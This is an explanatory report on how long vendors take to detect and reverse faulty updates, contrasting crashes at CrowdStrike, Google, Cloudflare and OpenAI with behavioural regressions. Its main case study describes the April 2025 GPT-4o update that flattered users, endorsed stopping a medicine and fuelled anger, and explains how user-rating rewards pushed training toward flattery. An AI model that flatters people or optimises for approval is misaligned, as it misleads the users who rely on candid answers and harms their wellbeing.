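# How long it takes to notice and undo a faulty software or AI update: crashes compared with changes in behaviour

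## What do release, detection and reversal mean, and how is the gap between them measured?

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file 78 minutes after starting to send it to customers' Windows computers. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the company finished rolling it back about five days after the rollout began.

Both companies had released a bad software update. An update replaces part of a program, or a file that the program reads, on machines already in use. Vendors constantly ship updates to close security holes, add features or save money on servers. A product that runs on the vendor's own servers, such as a chatbot, can change overnight without the customer installing anything. Vendors test updates before releasing them, but some bad ones get through. The harm then depends a good deal on how fast somebody notices the problem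 and how fast the vendor can reverse the update.

CrowdStrike's file crashed the computers that loaded it, whereas ChatGPT kept answering. This difference may explain the gap between 78 minutes and five days. Companies publish times that start and stop at different events, so testing that explanation requires defining release, detection and reversal first.

### Two kinds of fault

A loud crash is a fault that stops a system or makes it return errors, so the failure itself reveals the problem. For example, a banking app might close every time its owner opens it after an overnight update. A behavioural regression is a change after which a system still answers in the normal form, but the content or conduct of its answers is worse. For example, a navigation app might still show a map, a route and an arrival time after an update, but send drivers on longer routes than necessary.

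The kind of fault depends on what the user and the vendor's monitoring (automatic checks on things like error rates and response times) can detect, not on whether AI is involved. A payroll program with no AI in it can underpay people for months without one error message. An AI service can go down like any other website, and most recorded failures of AI services are of that kind. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, sorted high-severity incidents at Microsoft by their main symptom. Degraded performance made up 49.8% and failed deployments 35.7%. The remaining 14.5% were "invalid inference", in which the service returns a bad result without an error. Most of those were drops in response quality, and the rest were content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

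The 14.5% probably underestimates how often quiet faults happen, because Chen and colleagues could only count incidents that somebody had noticed, filed and traced to a detailed cause. Their list of causes also shows that a fault's cause is a poor way to separate crashes from quiet faults. A worn-out graphics chip is a physical fault, yet it can make a model put out gibberish while the service reports no problem.

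Slow service fits neither definition neatly. Since a monitor can time a response without reading it, slowness behaves more like a crash.

### From release to recovery

Faulty updates pass through a series of points in roughly the same order. Suppose a firm supplies online shops with a chat assistant that answers customers' questions, and it ships an update with a mistaken rule that customers may not return goods bought in a sale.

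| Point | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The change starts to reach users | Monday 09:00: the update goes live |
| Dormancy | The time between the release of a defect and the event that first makes it cause harm | Monday 09:00 to 14:00: nobody asks about sale goods until 14:00, when a customer does and gets the wrong answer |
| First signal | The earliest recorded alert or complaint that, looking back, pointed to the fault | Monday 15:30: a shop passes on a complaint |
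| Recognition | The vendor accepts that something is wrong, whether or not it knows the cause | Tuesday 10:00: after a dozen complaints the firm opens an incident |
| Diagnosis | The vendor identifies the change that caused the fault | Tuesday 11:00: an engineer finds the wrong rule |
| Mitigation | A step that reduces the harm before the faulty change is gone | Tuesday 11:30: human staff take over all questions about returns |
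| Removal | Nobody receives the faulty change any longer | Tuesday 16:00: the last server goes back to the old version |
| Recovery | Affected machines, users or decisions return to normal | Thursday 12:00: the shops have found and refunded the customers they turned away |

Time to detection is the time from release to recognition, in this case 25 hours. Time to reversal is the time from recognition to removal, 6 hours. Exposure is the total time from release to removal, 31 hours.

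The 25 hours fall into three periods. For the first five hours, there was nothing to notice. For the next hour and a half, the assistant was giving wrong answers but nobody had complained. For the last eighteen and a half hours, the firm had received a complaint but had not yet accepted that anything was wrong. Better monitoring might have shortened the second period, but only a different way of handling complaints would have shortened the third.

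Mitigation and diagnosis are not added to the sum, though they often explain its size. The staff who took over at 11:30 on Tuesday stopped nearly all of the harm, but the wrong rule stayed on the servers until 16:00. They could have stepped in before anyone knew the cause, because nobody needs to know what broke to send questions to a person. Recovery falls entirely outside exposure. In the invented case it took another 44 hours, which were still part of the incident for the customer who had needed the refund on Monday.

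### Where the clock starts

Engineers who run large services often start measuring later than release. *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, an O'Reilly chapter by a manager at Microsoft's cloud business Azure, describes three intervals. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running.) Time to detect ends when an operator can see the incident, time to engage when the right engineer is working on it, and time to fix when that engineer has mitigated it. The three add up to time to mitigate. Azure starts counting when the impact first becomes visible to the customer, even if its own monitoring missed it. Often, that is also when the service breaks its contractual promise.

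Measuring from when the impact becomes visible works well for a crash, because the customer knows as soon as the screen goes blue. That moment is much less clear in the invented case, because the customer at 14:00 on Monday read a polite, confident, wrong answer and had no particular reason to doubt it. Release is the better starting point for comparing crashes with regressions, because it does not depend on anyone noticing and the vendor normally has a record of it.

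Measuring from release has the drawback of including the time a fault lies dormant, which can be very long. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the July file configured a capability that had shipped on 28 February 2024 in version 7.11 of the company's sensor, the program that runs on each customer's machine. Four earlier files of the same type ran as expected in March and April. Only machines with version 7.11 or later crashed in July, which suggests that the weakness had been on them since they received that version. The exposure is 78 minutes measured from the release of the file, but 142 days measured from the release of that sensor version, and customers came to no harm for nearly all of those 142 days. Both figures are correct, so a long dormancy should be reported separately, alongside the time the vendor took once the fault was visible.

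### Why each point is hard to date

Many vendors send an update to a small share of users first and then widen the rollout, so the release has a start date and a finish date. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) first dates the ChatGPT update to 25 April, but later gives 24 April as the start of the rollout and 25 April as the end. Counting from the later date makes the measured exposure a day shorter.

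A fault can also spread after its release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that one bug began on 5 August 2025, at first affecting about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a change in how the company spread traffic across its servers began to increase that share. Exposure runs from 5 August, although many of the people who complained had been affected for only a few days.

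Complaints that a model has got worse are often unfounded, which also makes them hard to use as dates. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, considered one real Claude fault notable for that reason. The first complaint about a real regression therefore looks like all the others, and can be identified as the first signal only in hindsight. Recognition comes when the vendor decides that this time the users are right. Choosing the first signal in hindsight can also make a company's detection record look better than it was, and the software company GitLab has a rule against this. In GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, an incident counts as internally detected only if a linked alert fired at or before the time somebody created the incident. An alert that staff find and attach afterwards does not count.

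Vendors post notices about faults on status pages, but the date on a notice shows when it was posted, not when the fault began or ended. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes a fault that ran from 5 August to 4 September and that the company had already fixed. Its follow-up posts are dated 12 September. The dates become less reliable when other sites copy the notices. For the fault that Willison wrote about, Anthropic gave exact times, 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, which is 56.5 hours. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), an aggregator's entry for the same fault, lists it under 29 August with a length of "about 9 hours", although the text of the notice further down the same page gives the correct times.

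Outage reports on such pages need cleaning before they can be counted, because one outage can produce many reports. The Chinese provider Moonshot, for example, had opened 35 hourly tickets in a row for a single outage on 10 July 2026. In *AIDA*, a registry of outages at AI providers and the companies they depend on, Wu (2026) reduced 8,189 raw reports to 5,868 distinct incidents. Wu dates the start of each incident to the earliest reported disruption, including any start time the vendor published in a later postmortem, and ranks official sources above aggregators and user reports. Most diagnoses still cannot be dated, because 95% of the vendors' status reports give no cause. Wu's main analysis includes only disruptions lasting between one and 24 hours, which suits a study of outages but would exclude a fault that lasted 56.5 hours.

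Sometimes nobody recorded when a fault began. GitLab measures recovery from the start of customer impact or, if that field is empty, from when staff declared the incident. In the invented case, an empty field would reduce the measured exposure from 31 hours to 6, because the fallback leaves out the whole time to detection. EU law partly fixes this problem. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), banks and other financial firms measure an incident from when it occurred until they have resolved it. If they cannot tell when it occurred, they start from detection. If they learn that it began earlier, they start from the first trace in their logs or other data, or estimate the start if the records don't show it.

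The same regulation requires firms to measure downtime separately from an incident's duration, starting when a service becomes fully or partly unavailable. More than two hours of downtime on a critical service meets one of the thresholds for a major incident. On a plain reading, a service that stays up but gives wrong answers has no downtime, so the incident would have to last more than 24 hours to meet the same threshold.

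### Whose clock

Nearly all of these times come from the vendor, which has the logs but also a reputation to protect. Outside checks exist, mainly for crashes. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compared official status pages with Outage Report, a site where users report trouble. Users had reported trouble during four of the five major failures that the code-hosting service GitHub acknowledged, and during two of the four that Amazon acknowledged in its cloud service. The two records had little in common for minor failures. The vendor sometimes notices a failure before users do. On 13 July 2020, GitHub's staff began investigating a failure at 04:06 UTC and had identified the cause by 05:53, while most of their users were asleep or had stopped work. Users began complaining only in the morning.

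An incident can also be shorter or much longer for a customer than the vendor's figure. CrowdStrike's bad file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and a computer that was switched off for those 78 minutes was not exposed. One that downloaded the file at 05:26, a minute before it was withdrawn, stayed broken until somebody repaired it. United Airlines technicians had to fix more than 26,000 devices by hand, according to the airline's chief executive, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the release. The duration for a customer is even harder to measure with a behavioural regression, since the customer may never learn which answers came from the faulty version.

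A few conventions keep the cases comparable. Release means the start of the rollout, with the completion date given beside it. A public notice gives only the latest possible date of recognition, since a vendor must know of a fault before posting about it. Where a vendor has published only the exposure, this report gives that figure as an upper bound on the time to detection. CrowdStrike's review, for example, gives the start and end of the 78 minutes but not the time when staff recognised the fault, so detection took at most 78 minutes and may have taken far less.

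Davidovič's Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to show that statistics such as mean time to recovery are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends in production incidents. An average over publicly dated behavioural regressions would be even less useful, because there are few of them and each vendor chose its own start and end points.

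## How quickly were crashes noticed and undone?

CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft estimated the file hit 8.5 million Windows devices, or about 109,000 a minute on average. It was just after midnight in New York but a working afternoon in Sydney, so many people were using the machines that failed.

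### Why the CrowdStrike crash was impossible to miss

The sensor checks each computer for signs of attack, using detection rules that CrowdStrike sends out several times a day. The rules in the July file concerned named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data between them. CrowdStrike had defined this type of rule with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. In every earlier rule the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up a value for it. One of the two rules released on 19 July set a real condition there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, read memory past the end of the list (an out-of-bounds read), and crashed.

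According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the company's tests had missed the mismatch because all 12 automated test cases put a wildcard in the 21st field, so they never used it either. The program that checks new rules before release passed them because it compared them with the definition, which had 21 fields.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error stops the whole computer rather than just one program. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, a routine event. Restarting did not remove the file from the disk, so many computers crashed again as they started up. Users could tell that something was wrong without a monitoring system.

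CrowdStrike probably had its own signal too. Its sensors connect regularly to the company's servers, so a crashed computer drops out of the count of connected sensors. CrowdStrike later measured recovery by comparing that count with the count a week earlier. Its published accounts don't show whether the drop set off an alert or customers phoned first.

### The missing moment of detection

CrowdStrike's preliminary review and three of its other accounts leave out when anyone at the company first learned of the crashes. The first technical statement, *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), gives only the times of release and reversal. In a filing to the US securities regulator the following Monday, the company wrote that it had identified and isolated the issue, and gave 05:27 as the time of the reversal. The root cause analysis gives dates for the faulty sensor version and the later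 fixes, but lists no event between 04:09 and 05:27.

Congress did not obtain this figure either. A House subcommittee questioned Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, on 24 September 2024. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) contains the hearing record and the company's later written answers. Members asked how the file had passed testing, why it had gone to every customer in one session and who would compensate stranded passengers. One congressman praised how quickly the company had responded once it found the error, but neither he nor Meyers said how long the response took.

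Only the total exposure time, 78 minutes, is known. Staff might have noticed the fault within five minutes and needed 73 more to withdraw the file, or taken an hour to notice and 18 minutes to withdraw it. Any claim that CrowdStrike detected the fault "within minutes" is therefore a guess.

The reversal protected only computers that had not yet loaded the file. At first, technicians had to restart each crashed machine and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and Meyers credited them with most of the recovery, which took ten days in all.

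### Faults that waited for a trigger

The mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values was in the sensor from February but caused no crashes until July. CrowdStrike's preliminary review explains that new sensor versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. This staged release could not expose the fault because nothing yet used the 21st field. The rule files were not released in stages. Meyers told the subcommittee that the company released ten to twelve such updates a day and had treated them as configuration, not code. It has since begun to stage them too.

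Google's outage on 12 June 2025 had the same history. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by Ventrata, a Google customer whose web checkout depended on Google's cloud, reproduces Google's incident report in full. The report traces the crash to a feature added on 29 May to Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within quota. The new code could not handle blank fields, but it went out region by region without trouble because it would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Two weeks later, somebody made such a change, with blank fields in it. The change reached Google's databases around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

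At Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, the dormant weakness was a size limit. One module scores how likely it is that a bot sent each request, using a file that lists the traits to consider. The module had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate rows. The file grew past 200 entries, and the software that read it failed. Cloudflare's servers fetched a new copy every few minutes, so the bad file spread quickly.

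A new monitoring service caused OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024, but the harm appeared some time after the company began installing it on its server clusters. The service flooded the clusters' control systems with requests. The load grew with the size of the cluster, so a test on a staging cluster had not revealed the problem. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) attributes the delay to stored addresses. Servers need the control system to look up one another's addresses, but each temporarily kept the addresses it had already looked up. Those stored addresses expired over about 20 minutes, while the rollout continued.

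The table compares the four outages, with all times in UTC. Exposure starts at the change that triggered the fault, so it excludes the months the CrowdStrike fault lay dormant and the weeks the Google fault did.

| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | OpenAI, 11 December 2024 | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect enters service | 28 February 2024 | With the change itself | 29 May 2025 | Not published (size limit) |
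| Change that set it off | 04:09 | 22:51 to 23:20 | About 17:45 | 11:05 |
| First harm to customers | Not published | 23:16 | Seconds or minutes later | 11:28 |
| First signal | Not published | 23:13, automated alerts | Staff at work by 17:47 | 11:31, automated test |
| Diagnosis | Not published | 23:16 | By 17:55 | 13:37 |
| Removal | 05:27 | Not dated; by 03:38 | By 18:25 | 14:30 |
| Recovery | About 99% of sensors by 29 July | 03:38 next day | 20:49, later for some products | 17:06 |
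| Exposure | 78 minutes | At most 4 h 47 min | About 40 minutes | 3 h 25 min |

### The first alarm

OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare each noticed the problem within about three minutes of the first harm to customers. OpenAI's alerts fired three minutes before customers were affected. At Cloudflare, an automated test failed three minutes after the first errors, a person began investigating a minute later, and staff opened an incident call at 11:35. Google wrote that its reliability engineers were working on the incident within two minutes. It did not say what alerted them, but at that speed an automated alert is much more likely than a phone call.

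Counted from release, detection took longer, at 22 minutes for OpenAI and 26 for Cloudflare. OpenAI's figure is uncertain because the company's timeline puts the start of the rollout at 2:51 p.m. Pacific time, while the text above it puts the deployment at 3:12 p.m. If the later time is right, detection took one minute. OpenAI's change kept reaching clusters until 3:20 p.m., seven minutes after the alerts and four minutes after engineers had identified the cause.

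Google's customers noticed later than Google did. GitLab's *Incident Review* of the same outage puts its first monitoring alerts at 18:06, about 21 minutes after the policy change and some ten minutes after Google had learned the cause. GitLab's engineer on call received at least 17 pages within minutes. Google finished switching off the faulty code at about 18:25. Ventrata posted its first notice at 18:27, when its own systems still worked, and did not report problems with orders and payments until 18:45.

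Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began. The outage had also taken down the page for such notices. Some customers lost their own monitoring too, because it ran on Google's cloud. The dashboard for Google's office products, such as Gmail and Calendar, showed its first notice at 19:01, 76 minutes after the policy change.

Outside records confirm some of Google's timeline. GitLab's services began to recover at around 19:55 and finished recovering at 20:46, close to the 20:49 that Google (2025) gave as the end of the incident in an early summary. Nobody outside Google can confirm the two minutes to the first response or the ten minutes to the diagnosis. Google's pages give different start times for the incident: about 17:45 in the full report, 17:49 in the early summary and 17:58 on the office products' dashboard. The dashboard also runs to 23:00, when the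 last affected product recovered. The four-minute difference between the full report and the early summary hardly matters in a three-hour outage, but it is twice the response time that Google reported.

These three companies published minute-by-minute accounts because the outages were enormous. An error that affects one request in a thousand also counts as a loud crash, but it would take longer to stand out from ordinary failures. The three timelines are therefore good evidence of how fast a large operator notices a large crash, but weak evidence about smaller crashes.

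### Finding the cause

Cloudflare's engineers knew almost immediately that something was wrong, but spent two hours investigating the wrong causes. They first saw trouble in Workers KV, a data storage service that other Cloudflare products use, and tried to restore it by shifting traffic and limiting accounts. Some engineers also suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic until it fails.

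The suspicion of an attack was reasonable because the network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, and the query that built the bot file ran every five minutes on whichever part of the cluster answered. It produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Cloudflare's status page then went down by coincidence. The page does not run on Cloudflare's infrastructure, so an attacker seemed to be targeting both. Staff in the incident chat were also thinking of a recent run of very large attacks.

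The engineers became confident at 13:37 that the bot file was the cause, two hours and six minutes after the automated test had failed. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place across the network by 14:30. Some services took until 17:06 to recover, partly because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard.

Some outages lasted hours even though engineers found the cause quickly. OpenAI's engineers identified the cause at 23:16, the minute customers first felt the outage. But they were locked out of the control systems they needed to remove the monitoring service, because the service had overloaded them. The first cluster recovered at 00:36 and the last at 03:38, four hours and 22 minutes after the diagnosis. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had an easier fix, because the developers had built in an emergency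 switch for the new code. The switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in force everywhere after 40. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to return to normal.

### One fault, two symptoms

Cloudflare's outage was an obvious crash for only some of its customers. The company was moving traffic from an old version of its core software to a new one, and the bad file affected the two versions differently. On the new version, visitors to customers' websites got an error page. On the old version there were no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, while those who did not use it noticed nothing.

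By the definitions used here, the old version suffered a behavioural regression, because it gave each request a score in the usual form but the score was wrong. The same database change caused both faults and the same replacement file fixed them, so the regression lasted no longer than the crash. On its own, it might have lasted much longer, because Cloudflare's engineers were searching for the source of the error pages, and the wrong scores produced none.

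At 13:05, before they knew the cause, Cloudflare's engineers switched Workers KV and the company's login service, Access, to the older version of the core software. Error rates fell, but this did not mean that less of the network was using the bad file. Cloudflare acknowledged that the older version had the same fault, with smaller effects. The switch was still a sensible mitigation, because the outage of those two services was bringing down others. Cloudflare did not publish how many visitors were kept out by wrong scores, or when customers first complained about the scores.

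### Error rates at AI providers

OpenAI's December outage took down ChatGPT, its video generator Sora and the interface through which other companies use its models. The models were working, and the fault would have looked the same at any large internet company. The outage is unusually well documented, as the public record of most error spikes at AI providers is a few lines on a status page.

OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT Codex* (2025) is typical. It contains four notices from 7 July about Codex, the company's coding assistant, with no time zone given. At 21:35 OpenAI posted that it had identified elevated errors and was working on a mitigation. At 22:15 it posted that the mitigation was in place, and at 22:30, 55 minutes after the first notice, that the service had fully recovered. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025) covers a longer incident that November, with about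 four hours between the first notice, at 22:03 on the 7th, and the last, at 02:04 on the 8th.

These are all posting times, so neither interval sets an upper or lower limit on exposure. If OpenAI had posted its first Codex notice as long after the fault began as Google posted its first notice in June, the July incident would have lasted about twice as long as the interval on the page. The labels on the notices are also an unreliable guide to what staff were doing. In July, the "Identified" notice came 29 minutes before the "Investigating" notice, the reverse of the usual order.

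OpenAI gave no cause or start time for either Codex incident. It wrote that users were experiencing errors, but didn't say whether it first learned of them from an automated alert or from complaints.

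## Why did the flattering GPT-4o update run for days?

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, too quick to praise what people wrote and agree with them, a behaviour called sycophancy. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example from Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), a user wrote that they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT appeared to reassure them. According to Infobae (2026), another user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

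### Five days, by OpenAI's account

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI staff spent the next two days watching early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback". By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before every conversation to guide the model's behaviour. On Monday they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

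OpenAI named days but almost no hours, so each interval has a shortest and a longest possible length.

| Interval | Start and end | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Thursday to Sunday | 2 days | 4 days |
| Release to first mitigation (the new system prompt) | Thursday to late Sunday | Just under 3 days | 4 days |
| Time to reversal | Sunday to Tuesday | 1 day | 3 days |
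| Exposure | Thursday to Tuesday | 4 days | 6 days |

The midpoints of the ranges are about three days to detect the fault and two to reverse it. The total of five days is roughly 90 times CrowdStrike's 78 minutes. On Tuesday OpenAI had finished the rollback for free accounts, but paying users were still waiting, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

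OpenAI credited the new system prompt with removing much of the harm, but published no measurement of the effect. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted that a prompt could fully fix the problem, arguing that training builds sycophancy into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so an instruction cannot simply switch it off (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI went ahead with the full rollback, and Willison described the prompt change as a temporary fix. The flattery therefore probably eased on Sunday night and ended on Tuesday.

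### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI checks a new version of a ChatGPT model in four main ways. Staff run offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed sets of tasks without involving users. Experts try it by hand, and staff also test it for dangerous answers. If it still looks good, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their reactions with those of people using the old version.

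The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good, including those for behaviour. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how models should behave, discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

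OpenAI had known for at least eight months that it could not measure changes in a model's behaviour well. In its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024, it announced a new GPT-4o because, it said, users tended to prefer it. OpenAI added that it would like to explain how the answers differed, but that measuring changes in behaviour in detail was still a research problem.

Expert testers came closest to finding the fault before the release. They know the Model Spec well and spend a lot of time talking to each new model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. In hindsight their remarks were the first signal, but they were vague, and a manager reading them in April would have had trouble telling what to fix.

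The safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to help cause harm, though they also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Neither category included excessive praise for a user's business plan. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It published no safety scores for the April update. Since candidates go through the safety checks before the A/B test, the update presumably passed them.

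In the A/B test, users who received the new version seemed to like it, but some testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers and launched the update, then a week later called this the wrong decision.

The New York Times published a more critical account of that decision after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about that spring's model, but the company overruled it because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's own account mentions only "some expert testers". An objection from the responsible team would have been a much clearer warning than a few people's feeling that something was off. In both accounts, the A/B results were the deciding factor.

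By August 2025 OpenAI was reporting the results of internal tests for sycophancy. The company could have built such a test earlier, but had not made one a condition of release. Fortune took the failure as a sign that emotional responses are subjective and therefore hard to catch in testing, but the later tests make that explanation only partly convincing.

### Why the ratings made the fault look like an improvement

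OpenAI finishes training its chat models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. An example with invented scores shows how this could make a model more flattering. Suppose the existing signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the new signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. With the existing signal alone, training favours the candid answer. If the two signals count equally, the candid answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training favours flattery. The existing signal's scores are the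 same as before, but they have less influence on the total. OpenAI believes something similar happened, with the update's changes together weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The A/B test also looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly, so high ratings in the test showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were better. To tell whether they were better, OpenAI would have needed a measure that did not depend on whether people enjoyed them.

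Later research supports the idea that people reward flattery. The Tom's Guide article *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* summarises a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026, which tested 11 models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Given personal dilemmas, the models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. The study covered only personal dilemmas, so it does not show how people rate help with other tasks, such as spreadsheets.

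The timing of feedback makes the problem worse, because people rate an answer when they read it. Someone who wanted to hear that they could stop taking a medicine may well press thumbs-up, and that rating won't reflect any harm that comes later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

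The ratings are probably not the whole cause. The same update also changed how the model handled memory (what ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time to find out how much each contributed.

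OpenAI also described the ratings differently in its two statements. In the first, it presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it called the data an additional signal that came with this update. The second version surprised Willison because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

### Did users find the fault?

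The usual account is that OpenAI rolled back the update because users complained on social media, and the order of events is consistent with that. On Friday 25 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reports that examples of flattery flooded social media over the weekend. Late on Sunday, about 48 hours after his announcement, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised fixes, some of them that day. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) places this post after "days of complaints". When OpenAI announced the rollback on Tuesday, it thanked everyone who had spoken up.

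None of this shows that the posts alerted the company. The only dated complaint that Live Science reproduces is from 27 April, the same Sunday on which OpenAI recognised the problem. OpenAI wrote that its staff were already monitoring the update, and by "user feedback" it could mean posts on X, messages to the company or the thumbs-up ratings. The ratings are the least likely of these to have alerted the company, because they had probably helped the update pass its A/B test shortly before. They could still have worsened once hundreds of millions of people were using the model. OpenAI has not published an alert, a chart or a threshold that would show what alerted it.

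Complaints alone had also failed to get a reversal before. *Tone Shift*, Al-Sibai's article for the news site Futurism, describes weeks of complaints before Altman's post, which would put the earliest of them before 24 April. Altman himself blamed more than one update. The Decoder reports that, even while promoting the new version, he admitted that it still "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people) and promised a fix. If he wrote that on the Friday, the head of OpenAI had accepted that ChatGPT was too flattering two days before the company acted. OpenAI would then have taken about one day to detect the problem and two more to decide that it was bad enough to undo the update. On this reading, the complaints grew in number or the examples got worse over the weekend, while OpenAI's knowledge of the model's character stayed the same.

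An even earlier sign came in March. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that Altman and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails that month from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt it understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder points out that these messages sounded like praise but were a warning. They could be recognised as complaints only in hindsight, so a company that counted them as feedback would have recorded them as positive.

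The March emails also make it uncertain when the flattery began. OpenAI had previously updated GPT-4o on 27 March, and described the result in its release notes as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". If the flattery began with that update, users were exposed to it for at least 33 days instead of five, and the rollback would have left some of it in place, because it restored the version in use before 24 April. The emails arrived at some point in March, so they may even predate the 27 March update. OpenAI's account covers only the April update, which it says made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", a description that would also fit a model that was already somewhat sycophantic.

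People outside OpenAI complained publicly before the company publicly acknowledged the fault, and their complaints probably hastened the rollback. But some of the company's own testers had sensed a problem before the full release. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which signal led the company to act on Sunday.

OpenAI was clearer about another behavioural fault six weeks later. On 6 June 2025 it announced that it was rolling back a version of a different model, o4-mini, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, presumably the marks its filters put on text that may break its rules. OpenAI had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Monitoring caught this fault because OpenAI was already counting content flags, which flattery does not trigger.

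### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It said that in future it would announce even subtle changes and list their known limitations.

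Outsiders can't see how much weight managers now give to a tester's doubts, but they can check some of the other promises. OpenAI does run sycophancy tests. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reported that when OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in August 2025, after complaints that it was too formal, the company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures.

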